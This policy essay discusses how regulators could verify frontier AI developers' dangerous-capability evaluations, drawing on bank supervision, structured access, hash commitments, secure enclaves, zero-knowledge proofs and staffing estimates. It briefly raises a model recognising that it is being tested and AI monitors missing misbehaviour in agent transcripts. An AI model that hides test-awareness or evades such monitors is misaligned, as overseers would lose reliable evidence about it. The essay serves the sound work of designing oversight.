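The banking agencies accepted much of that last request in July 2026. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank can tell examiners that a document is highly sensitive. These documents include network diagrams, detailed penetration-test results (reports of authorised attempts to break in) and technical details of weak security controls. If the examiners agree, they may read the document at the bank, view it on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. They can still obtain the information for their files if they decide supervision requires it and their superiors approve.

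*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), which SIFMA wrote with eight other trade groups, goes further by recommending company-run applications that record what examiners view and restrict copying, downloading and printing. It also recommends discussing some security matters only orally. The groups say penetration-test results should not leave the bank at all, and they treat AI models and validation records as sensitive too.

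Much of this would suit AI evaluation records. An inspector can assess a hazardous task or a safeguard weakness on a screen in the developer's office, which leaves the regulator with no copy that could be stolen. But a summary can't replace the transcripts, because the developer would write it, and the inspector is there to check the developer's account. Inspectors can work from a sample of the transcripts if they choose the sample themselves.

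Reading transcripts on the developer's premises is slow. At ten minutes each, a sample of 299 would take about 50 hours. The inspector can't easily rerun an automated grader on screenshots, show a puzzling answer to an outside biologist, or compare the transcripts with those of next year's model. If the viewing application records every view, the developer also learns which files made the inspector suspicious. To address a similar problem with model access, the EU lets officials require developers to switch off such logging.

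A sensible compromise is for the developer to keep hazardous files while the regulator holds the run log, its own notes and a way to prove later that nobody has changed the files. The developer would have a legal duty to preserve the originals and produce them on request.

### Controlling people and accounts

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic. Working on site lets a developer protect sensitive systems with locked rooms and its own computers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that visitors are also more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task. Developers can keep visitors physically apart from other operations, but this prevents some of the chance encounters that make a visit useful. Visits also take up staff time on both sides, which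 Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing with standard contracts and a designated company liaison.

Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a project ends, make every other kind of access more dangerous. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend hardware security keys, only the privileges the job requires, accounts that expire automatically, and a checklist for closing access when an evaluator leaves. These measures are cheap. Their main drawback is that they can interrupt work, for example when an account expires mid-investigation and the inspector has to ask the developer to renew it.

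The hackers who broke into the OCC used an automated service account that belonged to no individual examiner, so giving inspectors accounts that expire would not have stopped them. A regulator has to monitor its automated accounts and its contractors as well as its staff.

Vetting and cooling-off periods guard against inspectors who misuse access they were properly given. Vetting delays an inspector's start, and a cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former inspectors from joining a rival developer, makes the job less attractive to people who could earn far more at a developer. Even with both measures, inspectors will remember the training methods they have seen, so it is better to limit what each inspector sees, even if this makes it harder for any one of them to understand the whole company.

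### Letting outsiders use a model they cannot take

Organisational rules depend on people keeping them. Technical methods can make some kinds of leak impossible, or at least much harder. In structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and outsiders use it through a controlled interface. The steps for the 100 laboratory tasks would be:

1. The developer opens an account that works only for the agreed model and period.
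2. The inspector's software sends the tasks, along with settings such as the number of attempts.
3. The developer's computers run the model and return the answers.
4. The inspector grades the answers and counts the successes.

The same approach can support deeper tests. An inspector might submit a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's activations, and receive only the result. Fine-tuning can work this way too, with the altered copy staying on the developer's machines. The developer must check each program to make sure it doesn't leak weights, which takes time and gives the developer some influence over the test.

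The inspector learns the model's answers but not its weights, while the developer can normally see the inspector's questions. The inspector also has to trust that the interface leads to the right model, because a dishonest developer could send the requests to a weaker one.

Structured access is nevertheless the only one of these technical methods already in routine use with frontier models, since most outside evaluations work through an interface of some kind. It needs little extra computation. Deciding what the interface should allow is harder. Hurel and colleagues quote Bucknall and Trager (2023), who found "little clarity" about which functions researchers would find most useful.

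### Fixing the evidence in advance

A developer can hash any file used as evidence, not only a model's weights, and cannot then change that file unnoticed. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or build a second file with the same hash.

Before running the 100 tasks, the hypothetical developer would separately hash the model's weights, the tasks, the marking guide and the settings. It would send the four hashes to the regulator, which would learn nothing from them about the contents of the originals. If an inspector later asked for the marking guide, the developer would have to produce the original, because a guide tightened after a bad result would not match the hash.

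Short or predictable files need extra protection. If the developer sends a hash of a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it reveals the score.

The same idea can protect a run log. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later link. If the developer sends the latest hash to the regulator every evening, the developer can't rewrite last week's runs without being caught. But if an employee never entered the run that scored 26, the chain will still be intact, so inspectors would still have to compare the log with computing records.

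Hashes also help with large samples. A developer with 54,000 transcripts can hash each one, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. Computer scientists call this a Merkle tree. Once the regulator has the final hash, which is usually 32 bytes long, it picks 299 transcripts at random. The developer shows each of them with the 16 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final one:

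2^16 = 65,536, which is more than 54,000, and 16 × 32 = 512 bytes per transcript

The developer can't alter the chosen transcripts after learning which ones they are, and the other 53,701 stay unread. All of this takes little computation on an ordinary computer, even for very large files, so a hash commitment is the easiest of these methods for a regulator to require immediately. It shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, though the file may have been false from the start.

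### Running the test in a sealed computer

Hashes don't solve the problem of running a secret test on a secret model. The regulator doesn't want the developer to see its tasks, and the developer doesn't want the regulator to hold its weights. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, lets them combine the two without either side seeing the other's secret:

1. Both sides read and approve the test program, and compute its hash.
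2. The processor loads the program into the enclave, hashes it, and signs a report with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the enclave is running the approved program.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the regulator sends the encrypted tasks and marking guide. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the model, grades the answers and releases a signed result, such as "the model with this hash completed 20 of the tasks with this hash."
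6. The enclave erases both sides' secrets.

Engineers call the signed report in the second step an attestation. It is stronger than a developer's own attestation because a chip has checked the program and the developer can't simply choose what to sign.

How much information leaks depends on the result the two sides agree to release. One score out of 100 carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits. A malicious test program would need about 19 billion runs to leak a model with eight billion 16-bit weights by hiding them in its scores. Releasing a pass or fail for each of the 100 tasks raises the limit to 100 bits per run, which is still tiny. Full transcripts release far more, but the regulator may need them to check the grading. If the tasks are the regulator's own, the enclave can send the transcripts to the regulator alone.

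Enclaves also offer some protection against selective reporting. The tasks stay encrypted until the regulator approves a particular run, so the developer can't secretly run the test five times and keep the lowest score. If the developer switches off the machine halfway through, the regulator will know that a run started and never finished. This protection doesn't cover the developer's own 100 tasks, which it can run elsewhere as often as it likes.

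*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that runs an audit inside an enclave and then lets users check that the model answering them is the one that passed. This would show whether the developer tested the same model it sells, without revealing the weights to outsiders. The design protects the secrets of the developer and the auditor even if neither trusts the other. A prototype ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model.

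Running a language model inside a hardware enclave slows it only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips reduced the number of words produced per second by 4 to 8%, and by less for bigger workloads. On ordinary processors, the reduction was under 10%. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Some openly released models have about a trillion, so testing a frontier model might require many protected chips, and the connections between them would need protection too.

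In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on a small trial evaluation. One side supplied the model and the other the test data, and an enclave kept each private. The trial showed that a government tester and a developer could operate such a system together. But it used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of a secret model, so it provided little evidence about the system's speed or security with a frontier model.

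### Who has to be trusted with the hardware

Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, the approved program and whoever has physical control of the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys can forge the signed reports, including reports about work that Nvidia chips are supposedly protecting. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine.

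That is a serious weakness if the developer owns the server, because the developer could fake a report that the approved program had run, or read the regulator's hazardous tasks. If the server were moved to the regulator's building, a dishonest official or an intruder might extract the weights. The two sides could use a guarded data centre run by a third party, with cameras and seals that both can inspect. Enclaves therefore reduce but don't remove the need for physical security and vetting.

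The approved program can also contain mistakes. If it counts a crashed task as a failure, the enclave will sign a score that is too low. Reading the program closely is ordinary work for a software engineer, but both sides have to agree on every change, so this method works poorly for tests that inspectors want to adapt as they go.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer runs the test on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct. The regulator checks the proof without seeing the weights.

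A simple check shows how someone can verify a calculation without repeating it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, and each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. The standard way to redo the multiplication takes 10,000³, or a trillion, small multiplications. The regulator can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, x, and test whether

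A × (B × x) = C × x

This takes only 3 × 10,000², or 300 million, multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Most proof systems do arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number p. In that case, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1 in p, and p can be extremely large.

In this check the regulator sees A and B, which for a real model would include the weights. Zero-knowledge systems combine random checks of this sort with commitments that hide the numbers. For the 20-in-100 result, the process would be:

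1. The developer commits to the weights, the tasks, the marking rules and the settings, as it would with hashes.
2. The regulator sends a random number, which fixes every random choice the model makes as it writes.
3. The developer runs the model and marks the answers.
4. It turns the whole calculation into a set of equations and computes a proof that all of them hold.
5. The regulator's computer checks the proof against the commitments and accepts or rejects the score.

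The regulator learns that the committed model completed 20 of the committed tasks, and nothing more about the weights, the tasks or the answers. The developer learns nothing new. Both must trust the mathematics and the software that turned the test into equations.

The second step is worth copying even without the others. If the regulator's random number allows only one valid run, the developer can't run the test several times and report the lowest score. The developer can still practice with other random numbers beforehand and choose a weak prompt, so the regulator also has to check the elicitation.

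*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could publish a proof that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a public test. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Keeping the test's tasks private as well requires a cryptographic commitment to them, and someone must still read the tasks to make sure they are worth using.

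### How much a proof costs

Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A developer can, in principle, check a whole finished answer in one pass, because the model computes its predictions for every position in a text at once. If each of the 100 answers fits into one such pass, the proofs would take up to 25 hours, plus the time to prove the grades.

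Proving each token separately, as the model writes it, can take much longer. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported about 150 seconds per token in *zkPyTorch* for a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. For 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to

100 × 1,000 × 150 = 15 million seconds, or about 174 days

A frontier model can be a hundred times larger, and an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. Proofs at that scale would take a lot of computing power, even if many machines shared the work and newer systems were much faster.

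Another difficulty is that most proof systems use whole numbers, while models normally run on decimals with rounding. The developer therefore proves the result for a slightly converted model, which may occasionally output a different word. Grading is a bigger problem. A proof can cover the grading of multiple-choice answers or, with more computation, grading by a second AI model, but it can't cover a biologist's opinion of a laboratory plan.

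For now, zero-knowledge proofs seem better suited to small components than to whole frontier models. A developer might use one to show that its filter for dangerous requests, often a much smaller model, caught a stated share of a secret set of prompts. The regulator could verify the figure without learning how to get past the filter.

### What no proof about one model can show

The table compares the technical methods. The costs are those of the published examples, not limits on what is possible.

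| Method | What the regulator learns | What the developer learns | What must be trusted | Extra cost | Largest model in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | The model's answers | Usually the tasks | The developer's interface | Small | Frontier models |
| Hash commitment | Whether a file has changed | Nothing | The hash function, and that the original file was true | Very small | Any size |
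| Secure enclave | The agreed result | The agreed result | Chip maker, test program, physical security | 4–8% less output on H100 chips | 70 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The score | Nothing new | The mathematics and the proof software | Up to 15 minutes for one pass | 13 billion parameters |

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a stated computation ran on a stated model, and hashes identify which model and test the statement refers to. None of these methods can establish that the test was good. If it is too easy to mark the 100 laboratory tasks as failures, or if the tasks have little to do with building a weapon, the regulator will learn little from the result even if the proof is valid.

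They also can't prove that no other model exists. The hypothetical developer could commit to a weak checkpoint, prove that it completed 20 tasks, and let its own engineers use a stronger one that completes 26. An enclave that serves customers could show them that they are using the tested checkpoint, but it wouldn't cover what the company runs internally. To look for an undisclosed model, a regulator would have to account for the developer's chips and computing jobs, question its staff and inspect its offices. If the regulator found one, it could demand the same test.

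## What technical staff does a regulator need?

To find a model that a developer has not disclosed, a regulator needs people who can read computing records, question engineers and recognise an odd answer. Most other checks on an evaluation record need people with the same skills. Few such people work for governments, and AI developers pay several times what a civil servant normally earns.

### The jobs that access creates

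The table lists who would be needed to check the hypothetical developer's claim that its model completed 20 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks, below a limit of 22.

| Job | Work on the claim | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Reruns tasks with better prompts and tools, fine-tunes a copy of the model, calculates the margin of error | Machine learning, software, statistics |
| Log examiner | Compares the run log with computing jobs and training records, asks about gaps | Data engineering and some auditing |
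| Interpretability researcher | Looks in the model's activations for signs that it recognised the test | Research experience with model internals |
| Security engineer | Protects the regulator's files and accounts, sets up enclaves, checks hashes | Computer security, including automated accounts |
| Biologist (or hacker, for a cyber test) | Judges whether the tasks resemble real danger and whether the graders were right | Practical experience, often a security clearance |
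| Interviewer | Asks engineers which runs they remember and who chose the limit of 22 | Investigation, with enough technical knowledge to follow up |
| Lawyer | Writes demands that can survive a court challenge, protects trade secrets and privileged papers | Administrative and confidentiality law |
| Case manager | Tracks requests, deadlines and answers that contradict each other | Organisation |

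The closest thing to an official list of the staff a regulator needs is the European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). In July 2026 it invited applications from technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to help enforce the AI Act. It lists ten technical backgrounds, including interpretability, the security of model weights, auditing, computing hardware, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The operations staff's duties would include flagging inconsistencies and missed deadlines in companies' answers.

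The notice has no separate profile for interviewers. The closest is the legal officer, who needs at least two years of relevant experience that includes audits, investigations or similar work. That may be enough for a formal hearing, but an interviewer who doesn't know what a checkpoint is will struggle to notice when an engineer has answered a slightly different question from the one asked.

A new regulator can't fill every job at once. To check evaluation scores, it should probably hire evaluation engineers and log examiners first, because missing runs and weak elicitation can change a score and are fairly easy to investigate with existing methods. It could hire interpretability researchers later, since their tools still raise many false alarms.

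### How many people AI regulators have

Reported staff numbers for the EU's AI Office vary. Before the office's new powers took effect in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On July 28, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

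If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had more than 70 people. But a New York Times article from late September still put the number at about 40, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may have joined other units or not yet arrived, or the Associated Press may have been describing the existing team. The European Commission also expects to offer about 40 enforcement contracts in 2027, if the budget allows.

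The EU AI Office has grown roughly as planned. Euronews (2025) reported 100 full-time posts in May 2025 and a plan for 140 by the end of that year. Hiring senior experts took longer. The safety unit got its first head in December 2025, about 18 months after the office was set up (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The European Commission announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, about 20 months after applications closed (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

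Some outsiders think the office needs several times as many supervisors. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

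Britain has more technical staff but no law for them to enforce. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute had about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU office.

The Next Web reported in 2026 that CAISI, the US federal testing centre, had fewer than 200 staff, and the real number could be much lower. California has given the work under SB 53 to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and New York's new AI office doesn't take up its duties until January 2027. Neither state appears to have announced how many people will do the work.

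### How many people watch a large bank

US bank agencies are far bigger, though they are shrinking. The OCC had about 3,500 employees before the recent cuts. The FDIC started 2025 with more than 6,000 and planned to cut about a fifth. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve Board said it would cut its supervision and regulation division from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026. Those figures exclude most of the Federal Reserve's examiners, who work for its 12 regional Reserve Banks.

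These agencies oversee thousands of banks, so the team at a single large bank is a better comparison. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The OCC's resident teams can be larger. It had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, when the London Whale trades went wrong.

JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees at the time, or about 4,000 for each of the 65 OCC examiners. Six inspectors at an AI developer with 5,000 employees would have a more generous ratio, at about 830 each. The OCC examiners failed to question the model that halved the London unit's reported risk, and more examiners might not have helped unless someone knew what to ask about the model's spreadsheet.

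It is too early to know how the cuts will affect bank supervision. When the Dallas office opened in 1983, most supervisors stayed behind and the thrifts they had supervised took more risk, which is a reason to worry. But the cuts also give an AI regulator a chance to hire. Most former bank examiners can't fine-tune a model, but they know how to choose a sample, interview a defensive manager and write a finding that survives an appeal.

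### A staffing estimate

The following estimate is illustrative. Suppose a regulator keeps six people working continuously on each of five developers:

6 × 5 = 30 field staff

Six technical staff is probably near the minimum. If a developer runs ten high-stakes tests on each of six new models a year, reading 299 transcripts from each of the 60 tests, at ten minutes apiece, would take about 3,000 hours, or nearly two people's full-time work. The other four would have to check the logs, rerun tests, interview the developer's staff and track how it uses its models internally.

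The field teams also need colleagues they can share. Assume 20 specialists in biology, cyber, interpretability and difficult evaluations, 10 people for security and computing, 8 lawyers, and 12 managers and support staff, which comes to 50. Finally, assume that a fifth of posts are unproductive at any time because the person is in training, on leave or learning about a new developer, or because nobody has filled the post. The total is

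(30 + 50) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 100 posts

The table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Calculation | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | (30 + 50) ÷ 0.8 | 100 |
| Four people per developer | (20 + 50) ÷ 0.8 | 88 |
| Fifteen people per developer, as at the smaller Federal Reserve teams of 2014 | (75 + 50) ÷ 0.8 | 156 |
| Ten developers | (60 + 50) ÷ 0.8 | 138 |
| A third of posts unproductive | (30 + 50) ÷ 0.67 | 120 |
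| Outside experts replace half the specialists | (30 + 40) ÷ 0.8 | 88 |
| Fifteen people at each of ten developers | (150 + 50) ÷ 0.8 | 250 |

The number of shared staff is the least certain estimate, because no government has yet run such an office. Shared staff also make a small regulator expensive, since this one would need about 78 posts even with only two developers to watch. If California, New York and the federal government each built a full inspectorate for the same companies, they would pay for the 50 shared staff three times over and compete to hire them. Sharing specialists would make more sense, if their confidentiality laws allowed it.

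Pour Demain's figure of 160 is close to the total at fifteen people per developer. This match only weakly supports either number, because the EU's supervisors also deal with many companies that are far from the frontier.

The salaries would cost little compared with what the companies spend. About 63 of the 100 posts are for field staff and specialists. If those posts paid $1 million a year each and the rest averaged $200,000, salaries would total about $70 million a year. That is about 0.4% of the roughly $17 billion a year that five developers would together spend if they barely met the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold of $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Computing and secure offices would add to the regulator's costs, perhaps substantially.

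### Competing with the developers' salaries

Thomas uses $1 million as a rough benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer's annual pay. Recent AI Office job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, although EU staff pay very little tax. The highest ordinary US civil-service salaries are just below $200,000.

Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, and this is one of the main arguments for the private industry body. Bank supervision is a partial counterexample. Congress lets the OCC and the FDIC set pay outside the ordinary federal scales and raise their money from banks instead of annual appropriations. A public AI regulator could ask for the same powers, but they would only reduce the pay gap, since bank examiners earn far less than $1 million.

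Britain's experience suggests that a regulator doesn't have to close the pay gap completely. The AI Security Institute pays more than most of the civil service, with advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, and has hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Wills argues that governments can attract talented people with public service and the authority to make decisions. The institute's staff have no such authority over developers, so part of the attraction must be the work. But a few well-known recruits don't prove that a government could find 60 people on the same terms.

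Besides salary, eligibility rules and slow recruitment also make hiring harder. The European Commission accepts only EU citizens, who must also pass a standard EU selection test. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and Risto Uuk said that candidates take other jobs while they wait months for an answer. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. At least two people moved there from the AI Office in 2025.

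The new EU contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. This limit brings in people with recent experience, but it also forces out inspectors who have just become good at the job, and their most likely next employer is a developer.

Politics also makes it harder for Washington to recruit from developers. Collin Burns, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run CAISI, but the White House pushed him out after four days. According to The Next Web, the reported reason was his connection to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Anyone at a developer considering the same move will have noticed, and a higher salary would do little to reassure them.

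### Levies and borrowed experts

A levy on the industry would at least make funding predictable. The EU's 40 new contracts depend on negotiations over the 2027 budget, so the AI Office can't guarantee those jobs. Under Thomas's plan, the industry body would set its own budget, subject to its supervising agency's approval. The law would keep the levy within a range, defined as a share of spending on computing, with a minimum to protect the inspectors from a hostile government and a maximum to protect companies from an inspectorate that keeps growing.

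Developers could also lend staff to the regulator. Thomas proposes seconding them to the committees that draft technical rules and leaving examinations to permanent employees. This division is sensible because an engineer on loan from one developer should not inspect that company, and its rivals could reasonably object if the engineer read their training records. Staff seconded from universities or another country's AI institute would have fewer conflicts of interest, though academics may have little experience with frontier-scale models.

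Thomas also wants each developer to name safety officers, who could need a licence from the industry body before signing off on an evaluation. These officers would know where the records are, which would save inspectors time. The developer would still employ them, so their signature would be an attestation, though the person signing would have a bit more at stake.

The EU can also appoint experts. Its scientific panel has 60, serving two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They should not be counted in the safety unit's headcount, because an expert can give useful advice on a difficult case, but someone else has to spend 50 hours reading transcripts.

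Private evaluators can do that kind of work, as Apollo's team of six at OpenAI is meant to show. But Lawfare calls the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models thin, and developers are already hiring from it and inviting its members to work inside their companies. A regulator that hires private evaluators still needs enough permanent staff to repeat part of their work and notice if the result is wrong.

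### Software that reads the logs

AI tools could let a small team review far more of the record. *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, an essay by mhsu2112 about bank supervisors, predicts that examiners will build their own programs to track a firm's practices between examinations. It also predicts that agencies will need "trust engineers" to guard against invented facts, mistaken actions and errors that spread from one step to the next. The tools would therefore remove some jobs from the staffing estimate and add others.

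Suppose an inspector wants to find serious misbehaviour in 54,000 agent transcripts, and 54 of them contain some. Reading everything at ten minutes each would take 9,000 hours. An AI tool that catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce this list:

- about 49 real cases
- about 1,079 false alarms

An inspector could read all 1,128 flags in about 188 hours, which saves a lot of time even though only about one flag in 23 is correct. These error rates are assumptions, and a real tool might be as unreliable as the AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation.

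The false alarms take time to review, but the inspector will at least see them. The five missed cases are harder to find, because a random sample of 299 unflagged transcripts would almost certainly include none of them. Finding no misbehaviour in that sample would therefore be very weak evidence that the tool had missed nothing. Planting known examples would be a better test, as it would be for the developer's own monitoring, but the tool may still miss a type of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

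A regulator that uses an AI model to read a developer's logs should choose one from a different company, or an openly available one that it runs on its own computers. If it used the developer's own model, it would depend on the product it was investigating and might also send the developer its questions. The most capable models come from the companies under inspection, so the regulator should accept that its choice may be somewhat less capable. A person should also read every transcript that supports a formal finding.

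### When inspectors leave for the industry

Inspectors who know frontier AI will get job offers from the companies they inspect. In 2002, the OCC examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington left to work for the bank. A Senate subcommittee reported two years later that he had advised against formal enforcement over the bank's weak money-laundering controls. Congress responded with a cooling-off rule that bars senior examiners from accepting pay from a bank for a year after leaving government if they were responsible for that bank for at least two months of their last year there.

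There is less evidence that bank examiners go easy on future employers. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced careers through a large collection of published CVs and found that more examiners left for banks when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more should leave when enforcement is weak, so the finding fits better with banks hiring people who understand strict rules. *Inconsistent Regulators*, which found state examiners more lenient than federal ones, also found no support for the revolving door as the reason.

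Both studies describe average behaviour, so neither rules out another case like Riggs. Evidence from elsewhere in government is less reassuring. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them.

AI may be closer to the worrying cases than ordinary banking is. An examiner who leaves the OCC can choose among thousands of banks, most of which they never inspected. An AI inspector who wants to stay in the field might have only five obvious employers, and might have inspected two or three of them. The gap between regulator and industry pay is also larger in AI.

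Staff departures matter even if they involve no favours between regulators and companies. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators' employees, especially the better-educated ones, were staying for shorter periods over time, and that more left for private jobs during economic booms. AI developers have been hiring through a boom for years, so the assumption that only a fifth of posts are unproductive could easily be too optimistic.

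Rotating inspectors between companies reduces the risk that they come to see a company as it sees itself. The longer paper by Wills suggests moving supervisors at least every five years. In AI, five years would cover many generations of models, so two or three years might be better. But each move wastes some of what the inspector has learned, and the inspector brings knowledge of one developer's secrets to a rival. The regulator could get part of the benefit by having a separate team ask every developer the same narrow question, such as whether its run log is complete. That team would see less of each company and could compare several.

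Wills also proposes a cooling-off period of several years, much longer than the US banking rule. AI changes so quickly that even a one-year wait would make a former inspector's knowledge of unreleased models much less valuable to a rival, and the inspector less employable for the same reason. The regulator could partly compensate inspectors by paying their salaries during the wait. If 12 of 100 staff left each year and half of them wanted to join developers, paying six people $200,000 each would cost $1.2 million. Someone with an offer of $1 million would still give up $800,000 by waiting.
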